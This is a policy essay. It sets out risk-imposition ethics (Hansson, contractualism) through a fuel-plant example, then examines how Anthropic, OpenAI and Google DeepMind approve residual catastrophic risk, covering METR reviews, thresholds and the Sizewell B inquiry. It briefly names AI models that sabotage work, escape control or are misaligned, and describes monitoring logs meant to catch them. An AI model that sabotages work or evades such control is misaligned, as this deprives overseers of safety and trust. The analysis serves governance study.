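The first rule is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. The second protects the neighbours, but it would also forbid most driving, because drivers endanger people who gain nothing from their journeys. The third allows driving, because people who accept the danger from other drivers may also drive. The fourth extends this to different kinds of risk. For example, someone may live near a factory whose products they never use, but buy from another factory that endangers people elsewhere.

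Hansson adds the fifth rule because the fourth could allow a society in which one class is safe and the other does all the dangerous work. The workers might be slightly better off than they would be outside society, even though nearly all the gains go to others. The person exposed must therefore get a fair share of what the system provides, as well as being better off because of it.

Suppose the plant's neighbours are also customers of nine similar plants elsewhere, and save £100 a year from each. They gain £900 and bear a risk worth £200 at the British value, so the system seems to benefit them. If everyone in the country lives near one plant and buys from the other nine, it also looks fair. But if the neighbours would need £1,400 a year to accept the risk, £900 is not enough. And if companies put all ten plants near the same poor town, the residents could save £900 a year and still have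 a strong complaint about fairness.

Under cost-benefit reasoning, the operator has to show that the total benefits of a risk outweigh its total harms. Hansson's criterion instead requires the operator to justify exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, and a large benefit to other people doesn't justify exposing her.

A critic could object that "system" is too vague. If it means all of modern society, nearly everyone benefits and the fourth rule excludes almost nothing, but if it means a single industry, the rule excludes many useful activities. The result then depends on the word "equitable", which Hansson doesn't define. The rule could also excuse a risk that the operator could easily have avoided, on the grounds that the person exposed benefits from society overall, though that person may still object to the risk.

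Hansson calls the criterion preliminary and says it needs specifying in several respects. A duty like ALARP, applied alongside it, would deal with pointless dangers. The vagueness is harder to remove, because the exchanges that make up a society have no natural boundary. Still, under the criterion, the operator of the original plant clearly may not expose the neighbours to risk unless it can point to something they receive in exchange.

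### Contractualism before the fact

Contractualism is the view that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon developed it most fully in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, and objections from different people are not added together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with a choice between killing one man, Bob, and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is stronger than any one person's objection to discomfort, so killing him is wrong however many people it would spare.

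Risk complicates this because the people affected could object at two different times. Before the fact (ex ante), each neighbour can object to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. After the fact (ex post), the objection can be made on behalf of someone who was killed.

Johann Frick argues for the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018) describes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but it is the better choice for each child considered alone. A doctor treating only one child would choose it, and Frick thinks the presence of the others doesn't change this. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what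 was best for their child.

The operator can't tell the neighbours this, because they bear risk from the plant and get no benefit. Frick calls such cases competitive, because people's interests conflict even before anyone knows who will be harmed. Ex ante contractualism compares the strongest individual objection on each side. Closing the plant would cost a customer £100 a year, whereas keeping it open costs a neighbour the equivalent of £200. The neighbour's objection is stronger, so on this view it would be wrong to run the plant as it is, even though the total benefits are 500 times the total costs, and adding 50 million customers would not change that verdict.

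Contractualists need not measure burdens in money, so these sums only illustrate the method, but they show how much its verdict can depend on the figures. The verdict would change if the plant saved each customer £300, or if the risk were 1 in 100,000. It might also change if closing the plant would put someone out of work. Losing a job is a greater burden than a 1 in 10,000 risk, so the loss to one employee could justify keeping the plant open even though the savings to a million customers could not.

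Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many contractualist principles are disguised cost-benefit reasoning, and that the rest would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks. The first criticism is fair when everyone shares the risks and benefits equally, because the option with the highest total net benefit is then also best for each person. It doesn't hold for the plant, where contractualism and cost-benefit reasoning give different answers.

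In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) also prefers the ex ante view and tries to separate good uses of adding up benefits across people from bad ones. His example is ambulances, which are allowed to break traffic rules even though this sometimes kills people. The policy slightly raises everyone's risk on the road, but anyone may need an ambulance one day. A policy that maximises total benefits can therefore be justified to each person if each stands to gain from it. A public authority can't justify the fuel plant to its neighbours this way.

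### Contractualism after the fact

On the ex post view, which Scanlon originally held, the plant must close because we know somebody will die, even if nobody knows who. That person's objection to dying outweighs any customer's objection to losing £100. The same reasoning would seem to forbid air travel, because debris from aircraft will eventually hit someone on the ground. Elizabeth Ashford and others consider this far too restrictive, and Scanlon later moved to the ex ante view, crediting Frick.

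Endörfer defends a version of the ex post view that applies only to foreseeable harm, meaning harm that at least one person is almost certain to suffer. Whether the plant causes foreseeable harm depends on how the deaths would occur. If it slowly pollutes the air, so that each death is independent of the others, there is about a 10% chance of at least one death in any year and a 98% chance over 40 years. If the danger is instead a single explosion that would kill all 1,000 neighbours, the chance of any deaths over 40 years is only 0.4%. Each neighbour's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

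The ex post view would therefore forbid the polluting plant but might allow the explosive one. Regulators who limit societal risk do the reverse, since they are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. This seems a serious weakness in the ex post view. Endörfer allows discounting harms below the threshold by their probability, but that doesn't explain why spreading the deaths out should make the plant so much worse.

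The period over which risk is counted also matters. Endörfer's rule of thumb is that a harm is expected if each of *n* people has about a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it. The polluting plant reaches that level after ten years, when the chance of at least one death is only 63%. An operator who applied for a new permission every year might never reach it. James similarly argues that the risk from one trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to consider, but the authority that sets traffic rules can see the effect of thousands of trips. The relevant decision about the plant is surely whether to permit it for its whole working life.

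The ex ante view also has trouble when nobody knows who is vulnerable. Suppose the plant saves each customer £300 a year, so the ex ante view allows it, and its emissions are deadly only to people with a rare gene. Four of the 1,000 neighbours have the gene and will die within the next 40 years. While nobody knows who they are, each neighbour's average yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. If a blood test identifies them, four people can object to certain death and the plant must close, so the operator has a reason not to offer the test.

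Rüger raises this objection with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot one hostage, whose box won't stop the bullet, or disfigure the other 25. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualists say that person should live. If the boxes are opaque, the ex ante view allows the person in the weak box to be shot, because each hostage probably gains from that choice. Rüger doesn't see why it should matter whether the glass is opaque. Frick replies to a similar case that there is a limit to what people can be expected to spend on finding out who is at risk. That may excuse an operator who can't afford a test to find out, but it doesn't excuse one who avoids an inexpensive test.

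Some of the unknown people exposed to a risk are not yet born. Derek Parfit imagined a community whose energy policy raises living standards for a century but risks a catastrophe several centuries later. As Erman and Möller report, the philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that the community wrongs those later people even if the catastrophe never happens, just as people wrong their contemporaries when they endanger them for a small gain. The later people are like the plant's neighbours, except that they can't move away, complain or receive payment directly from the customers.

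### Paying for the risk or for the harm

On the ex ante view, the neighbours can reject an uncompensated plant if compensation is affordable, because a payment would improve their prospects while the customers kept nearly all of their savings. An annual payment of £200 to each neighbour would cancel the burden in the calculation above, but a promise of £2 million for each death would also cancel it, at the same expected cost of £200,000 a year.

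Endörfer thinks that the ex ante view can't explain why the difference matters. Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. The chance of this injury was one in a million, and full compensation for it would be $500,000. Before the accident, a person who is indifferent to risk would value a promise of that compensation at 50 cents. On the ex ante view, an airline could therefore pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and owe Jeb nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous.

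A defender of the ex ante view could say that people are cautious and would prefer insurance, or that everyone has a duty to help Jeb anyway. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment would persuade a cautious person, and that the duty to help might cover a trip to hospital but not years of lost income. If the duty did cover everything, the ex post view would also permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. This seems right about injuries, because someone who can be compensated should not have to rely on having once received 50 cents.

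Death is different because no payment can compensate the person who dies. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view then forbids the activity unless stopping it would lead to at least as serious a loss for more people. The plant could run if its cheap fuel prevented more than four deaths from cold over 40 years, but it must close if it only saves money. Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a related limit, that it is wrong to impose a risk of more damage than anyone could realistically repair.

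Even when money can repair a harm, paying for it also doesn't always justify the risk. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people fire a partly loaded gun at a stranger's legs as long as they pay for any injury. The stranger could reject the rule even if the payment were generous, because it would let others use their body for a fee. The operator of a useful plant doesn't treat its neighbours that badly, but it comes closer to doing so if it sets the payment without consulting them.

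### What the operator would have to provide

| Argument | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Aggregate benefit and Kaldor-Hicks | Evidence that the customers gain more than the neighbours lose |
| Rights against risk | A reason strong enough to override the right, and perhaps compensation |
| Actual or tacit consent | Agreement by people who understand the risk and could refuse it |
| Hypothetical consent | Terms that people would accept without knowing which side they would be on |
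| Hansson's criterion | A fair system of exchange that benefits each neighbour |
| Ex ante contractualism | A burden on each neighbour no greater than the one that closing the plant would put on someone else, which may require payment in advance |
| Ex post contractualism | No foreseeable deaths, unless closing the plant would cause more, and full compensation for injuries |

Of these arguments, only the first and Harsanyi's version of hypothetical consent let the operator leave the neighbours with nothing whenever the total gain is large enough. Harsanyi's version allows this because his imagined chooser might turn out to be a customer.

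The operator could meet several of the other requirements cheaply. Paying each neighbour £1,400 a year would leave every customer with £98.60 of their £100 annual saving. The operator could also offer to buy the home of anyone who wanted to leave. If the neighbours lived in 400 houses worth £300,000 each, buying every house at full price would cost £120 million, a little more than the customers save in one year. Neighbours who stayed after a fair offer would have come much closer to agreeing to the risk.

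## How AI companies decide to accept the remaining risk

At the leading AI companies, the people who judge whether a model's remaining risk is justified mostly work for the company that built it. By contrast, a nuclear operator whose plant would expose its neighbours to some risk must satisfy a regulator that can refuse it a licence. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an unusually full account of how it judges remaining risk, in a policy that it rewrote in February 2026 and had amended four times by July.

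### From assessment to approval at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in mid-November. It is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence. Every three to six months, the company has to publish a Risk Report on its models, which it produces as follows:

1. Anthropic's experts estimate the risk that remains after safeguards for each of the main dangers. These are chemical and biological weapons, models that sabotage work people rely on them to do, and automated research that speeds up AI itself.
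2. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods in the draft. The company usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The report explains whether, and why, Anthropic believes that the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is the risk-benefit determination.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide on any development or release plans that depend on it.
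5. They send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which elects some of its directors.

The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision once the chief executive and the officer have made it. They have a larger role, as do outsiders, in some situations:

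| Situation | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| The case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other developers' models | The board and the Trust must approve the report too |
| The report covers a model past the AI research threshold, and the public version leaves out important information | At least one outside reviewer must assess the full report |
| The Trust requests an outside review | Anthropic must arrange one, which may be public or private |
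| Anthropic wants to change the policy | The board must approve the change, in consultation with the Trust |

A model passes the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research is dramatically speeding up AI progress.

The Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power because one person proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives reports that colleagues have broken it. There are some checks on this power. Staff can report violations to someone else, and at least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. Apart from the company's leadership and any outside reviewers,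 only these employees, whom Anthropic pays, can read the whole case for accepting the risk.

The timing also limits what outsiders can do. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, although it publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish this analysis after determining that the model poses significantly higher risk. Outside reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may act before they respond. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board considers the report, but does not yet require this.

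### From acceptable risk to justified risk

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Version 3 replaced this promise with a requirement to explain whether the risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world".

The old policy had become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

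Anthropic gave a different reason for the rewrite. Its old promise applied whatever other developers did, but the danger to society depends on all of them. If one company paused to build safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

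In British terms, Anthropic has moved from a limit towards a cost-benefit test. Suppose a new model needs a safeguard that will take a year to build. Under version 2.2, if the risk without the safeguard was unacceptable, Anthropic had to wait, however useful the model was. Under version 3.4, it may release the model at once if it believes the benefits are large enough. The old promise was weaker than a British limit because Anthropic never put a figure on "acceptable", but it created a presumption in favour of stopping.

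The new rule is a weaker promise, but it may give people exposed to the risk more honest reports. A company that has promised never to accept an unacceptable risk has an incentive to call a risk acceptable when it wants to release a model. Version 3.4 lets Anthropic describe a risk as high and go ahead anyway. It also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as risky.

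Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has or will soon have a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In both situations, Anthropic is least at risk of losing the market to a careless rival by waiting. The promises offer little protection in a close race between companies with poor safeguards, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most.

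Anthropic can also change the thresholds. In May 2026 it narrowed the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. In July it revised the AI research threshold so that it isn't met if automated research makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Each change has a sensible rationale. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, a leading developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. On that view, outsiders can learn less from the thresholds than from the character of the people applying them.

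### Whose benefits count

In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic made the risk-benefit determination in two sentences. It rated the risks as low but cautioned that its work might be accelerating AI development in ways that are hard to analyse. It concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do useful things.

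The useful things described in the preceding pages fall into three groups. Anthropic promotes uses of Claude that it considers especially beneficial, for example by giving charities discounts of 70–75% and building tools for geneticists. It develops safety methods that other companies can copy, such as filters against dangerous requests. It also uses its credibility as a leading developer to inform governments and the public about AI.

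Most of these benefits come from having Anthropic among the leading developers, not from a particular model. Counting them is legitimate, and Anthropic deliberately left out the benefits that the AI industry as a whole provides. But they make the determination hard to test. A fuel plant's customers can say how much they save, whereas nobody can measure how much safer other companies are because Anthropic exists. Anthropic did not quantify either side of the comparison. It wrote that the section might have to play a larger role if the risks rose.

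Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Anthropic also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It found no evidence of misuse but worried that its safeguards might have similar gaps elsewhere. The company again concluded that it passed the societal cost-benefit test.

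The August list of benefits, as Mowshowitz summarises it, included the delayed release of a powerful model, Anthropic's refusal to cross certain lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for some safety laws and its openness about risk. Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of these claims but thinks Anthropic "cannot be objective about this". Hansson and Hermansson's model covers the same problem in its seventh question, whether the decision-maker profits from other people's exposure to risk. The main benefit in the determination is Anthropic's continued success, which is also what its executives have most reason to want.

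The August report did give numbers for one danger, the development and use of a new biological weapon by a well-resourced group. Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that each such group would try, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that the group would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplied, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. Anthropic's overall range was 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which would be consistent with about ten such groups. Mowshowitz thinks that even the top of this range is too low.

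These numbers allow a rough calculation. The top of the range is about 1 in 500 a year. If the weapon would kill 7 million people, about the official toll of COVID-19, and a model raises the chance of an attack by a tenth, the model would cause 1,400 expected deaths a year. At Britain's £2 million per death, that is a yearly loss of £2.8 billion. A widely used model could well bring benefits worth more than that, so Anthropic might still pass its own test. The yearly risk to each person in the world would be about 1 in 6 million, below the level at which British regulators usually stop asking for reductions. The one-tenth figure is invented, but if Anthropic included its own figure in its determination, readers could see how much risk it was accepting on their behalf.

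Even this calculation would not show who gets the benefits. The policy refers to benefits "to the world" and does not address whether the people at risk receive any of them. Using such a total resembles applying the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a project can pass even if some people bear the risk and get none of the benefits.

Anthropic does consider distribution, but in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) rather than its Risk Reports. One of the five goals on the report's page is that everyone should share the benefits of AI. In one of the report's examples, a team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. In another, the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to write reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour. Patients there may benefit without ever having used a chatbot. The examples show that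 some non-users gain, but not how many, or whether their gains outweigh their share of the risk. If the Risk Reports included this material, Anthropic would have to address the people who don't benefit.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that asking, as people usually do, whether AI's benefits are worth its risks wrongly treats the risk as fixed, when it depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it (Amodei, 2026). This is a good argument against a single verdict on everything a company does because, as with Microsoft's comparison of benefits and residual risk, a company can pass while ignoring a much safer way to obtain the same benefits. To act on Amodei's point, a company weighing risks and benefits would have to compare its chosen plan with alternatives, such as releasing later or to fewer users.

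### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk one developer's model adds, given the risk that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic's argument about pausing while other developers continue is one version of the argument from marginal risk. How well that argument works depends on how the risks from different developers combine.

Suppose five companies offer models that are equally helpful to someone planning a biological attack, and that together the models raise the chance of an attack by one percentage point a year. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker can use another, so the chance hardly changes. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero, even though the five together have added one percentage point.

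Suppose ten companies each have a 0.1% chance a year of losing control of a model, with disastrous results. The total risk is about 1% a year. A company that stops development reduces the total by 0.1 percentage points, as much as if it were the only developer, even though nine-tenths of the danger remains. If all ten accept their share because it is small beside the total, the public faces a 1% annual chance of disaster that no company has had to justify.

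The argument has force when an attacker could easily switch to another model, but much less when the danger comes from a company's own systems. For example, a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model any less likely to escape control during internal use.

A developer can also increase the risk that its rivals pose. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its effect on the pace of the industry was a meaningful caveat to its low ratings. According to Mowshowitz, its August report identified several ways this happens: rivals copy its models by training on their answers, use Claude in their own AI research, pick up Anthropic's ideas, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible. Mowshowitz adds that competitors work harder when they are behind. A complete marginal analysis would count these effects, which might make a company's marginal risk larger than the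 direct risk from its own models. It would also count the safety methods that rivals copy, which reduce the risk.

British regulators do not let a chemical works exceed its risk limit just because the works next door is more dangerous, so neighbours of a well-run plant do not lose protection when a badly run one opens. Small risks from individual sites can still add up to a large total risk.

Britain can maintain this position because the same regulator supervises both sites. A careful operator does not lose its business to a reckless one, and closing a plant removes the danger it posed. Nobody has comparable authority over every frontier AI developer, and if one company stops, another may take its place. This is the best reason to take Anthropic's argument seriously, but it supports common rules more than it supports any one company's decision to continue. Anthropic accepts this, and its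 policy describes the best arrangement as one in which third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

Anthropic has made marginal-risk arguments harder to use. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on such an argument to proceed, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays "a major role", the board and the Trust must approve the report. The strongest internal check therefore applies when the temptation to proceed is greatest. However, the officer who interprets the policy is also one of the two people who approve the report, so the people this check would constrain initially decide whether the argument plays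 a major role.

### Approval at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of staff appointed by the company's leadership reviewed the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and made a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designated, then made the final decision, including whether to accept any residual risk. The board could reverse these decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee could review them and demand information. Under its May 2026 framework, OpenAI also records why it considers the residual risk acceptable.

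This gave the board a clearer power to overrule management than Anthropic's policy spells out. But OpenAI's committee, unlike Anthropic's Trust, did not have to approve decisions that relied on competitors' behaviour.

A separate clause in the 2025 framework allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but only after rigorously confirming that this had happened. OpenAI also had to judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

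The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the worst in the industry, but it doesn't prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI lowers its own from 95% to 70%. OpenAI would still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with the same clause could then settle at 65% by the same comparison. Each could argue that attackers already had the rival's model, so its own change made little difference. The duty to announce the change would at least let outsiders see this happening.

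Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left the decision to the "appropriate corporate governance body." When a model reached one of the critical capabilities, that body had to find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework named several internal councils that might approve the company's response, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence. Outsiders could not learn who would be on the deciding body or what would make it refuse.

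All three arrangements separate the staff who assess a risk from the people who accept it, which is useful because a product team under pressure to launch does not make the final decision. But none of them includes the most important separation at a nuclear plant, which is between the party that gains from the activity and the party that permits it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review can partly make up for this if the reviewer sees enough evidence and can publish an unwelcome conclusion. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times, on different terms.

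In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about their use of AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August report's section on misaligned models using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. Even when the company behaves well, a reviewer who knows it can suppress the result is in a weaker position than a government inspector.

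METR had much better access when it studied whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

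That figure matters because Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling of the pace of progress. The policy compares the current pace with the pace expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace Anthropic has seen without such help. If models normally became nine times more effective in a year, doubling the pace would make them 81 times more effective, which is two years' progress in one. To meet the threshold, automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

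METR's main estimate, based on an index that combines many test scores, was that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On these figures, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. On this evidence, Anthropic could be on either side of its threshold.

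Readers cannot check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This may well be true, and publishing the information might increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions mean that the public has to rely on METR's judgement, although METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to disclose that material had been redacted.

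A second review shows that the public version of a report can omit important details. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was accurate but did not show how close to two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

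METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The review also considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

### The threshold in the prospectus

Five days after METR published these reviews, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amendment to its S-1, the document an American company files with the securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions:

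| Filed in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Anthropic stressed that it had not based the determination on observations of current models. A day earlier, in the document describing its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are consistent because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it either observes or expects. Including expectations makes sense because test scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has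 happened, so a company that waited for them would act late.

However, an expectation is harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner also notes that Anthropic had redacted material from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

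Meeting the threshold brings several of Anthropic's plans into effect. It intends to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, pursue ambitious security research, and test its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to find flaws. Its Risk Reports on this work are to have at least one disinterested outside reviewer. A separate rule requires review of heavily redacted reports, but whether it now applies is less clear. The rule depends on Anthropic concluding that a particular model has crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic's conclusion was about the overall pace of progress. The next Risk Report will show how Anthropic interprets the rule.

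The threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause suggests that Anthropic's leaders take the danger seriously and will give up some revenue because of it. But the policy leaves the decision to pause to Anthropic's discretion, so the company can also resume releases when it chooses.

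### What investors and the public can do with the disclosure

The S-1 is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the October version that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. An investor who reads this can decline to buy, offer a lower price or sell later. American law also lets buyers of the shares sue if the prospectus is materially false or misleading. These rights give the company a strong reason to be accurate, which may be why the threshold statement appeared in a prospectus before a safety report. They also give the company a reason to disclose every danger it can think of, because investors would have little basis to complain later about a risk they accepted in writing.

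An investor who reads that sentence in the filing and thinks the risk is too high for the expected return can put the money elsewhere. People who own no shares can read the same sentence, but they remain exposed to the risk and have not been offered a return. They can cancel a subscription, write to a legislator or quote the filing in a campaign, and researchers and journalists can ask what Anthropic expects from its future models. None of this entitles them to an answer, to the redacted evidence or to a hearing before the company makes its next decision.

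## Public procedures that stand in for individual consent

In 1980s Britain, people who lived near a proposed nuclear power station could get a public hearing before the government decided whether to allow it. This procedure took the place of each person's consent. Residents could question the company's witnesses and call their own, but none of them could stop the station by refusing to accept the risk.

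### Judging as citizens

The Health and Safety Executive wanted the people who bear a risk to judge it, but accepted that they cannot do so individually once society regulates the risk. The two positions are compatible if people judge together, as citizens. The Executive thought society should use political and legal means to decide whether to build a reactor, as with any other large transfer of costs and benefits.

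The regulator's job is therefore limited to estimating the risk, ruling out what is intolerable, making operators reduce the rest and telling the public what it has found. The Executive left it to "Parliament and the public" to decide whether nuclear power is worth the remaining risk.

The weakness of this answer is that Parliament represents the whole country, while the people most exposed to the risk live near the plant. HSE acknowledged in 2001 that a risk can be tolerable to society as a whole even though some people would not agree to have it imposed on them.

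### From application to licence at Sizewell B

In January 1981 the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state-owned company that produced most of the electricity in England and Wales, applied to build a reactor at Sizewell on the Suffolk coast (Layfield, 1987, *Sizewell B public inquiry*). Layfield, a barrister, held a public inquiry into the application, with 340 days of hearings between January 1983 and March 1985, 195 witnesses and over 4,000 letters of objection (Kay, 2001, *Meeting of closed minds*).

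| Step | What an objector could do | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry, 1983–85 | Give evidence and question witnesses | Nobody, though Layfield could recommend refusal |
| Commons debate, February 1987 | Lobby an MP | Nobody, because MPs had no vote on the station |
| Consent, March 1987 | Ask a court whether the decision was lawful | The Energy Secretary |
| Site licence | Write to the inspectors | The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of the Health and Safety Executive |
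| Operation | Read the published results of safety reviews | The Inspectorate, before each restart |

Objectors at the Sizewell inquiry had to pay for their own lawyers and experts. Hansard's *Sizewell reactor inquiry*, part of the official record of Parliament, shows that they asked for public money before the inquiry opened and that the government refused. The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) could pay for its case out of its income from electricity bills, including the objectors' bills.

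Layfield recommended consent. He found that the country's need for the station outweighed the local interest in conservation, and that the reactor was safe enough to be tolerable. He also wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and asked the Health and Safety Executive to publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. The Executive did so in February 1988, eleven months after the Energy Secretary, Peter Walker, had approved the station, so Sizewell's neighbours had no published guidelines to judge the decision by when he made it.

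Walker let the Commons debate Layfield's report before he decided, but said he would only listen. The debate was on a motion to adjourn, so MPs could not vote for or against the station. Stanley Orme, who spoke for the Labour opposition, complained that the report ran to over 3,000 pages but did not mention Chernobyl (Hansard (1987)). The disaster happened in April 1986, a year after the hearings closed, and Orme thought the inquiry should have been recalled. He also pointed out that the independent economists whose evidence had persuaded Layfield that nuclear power was cheaper than coal no longer thought this was a safe assumption.

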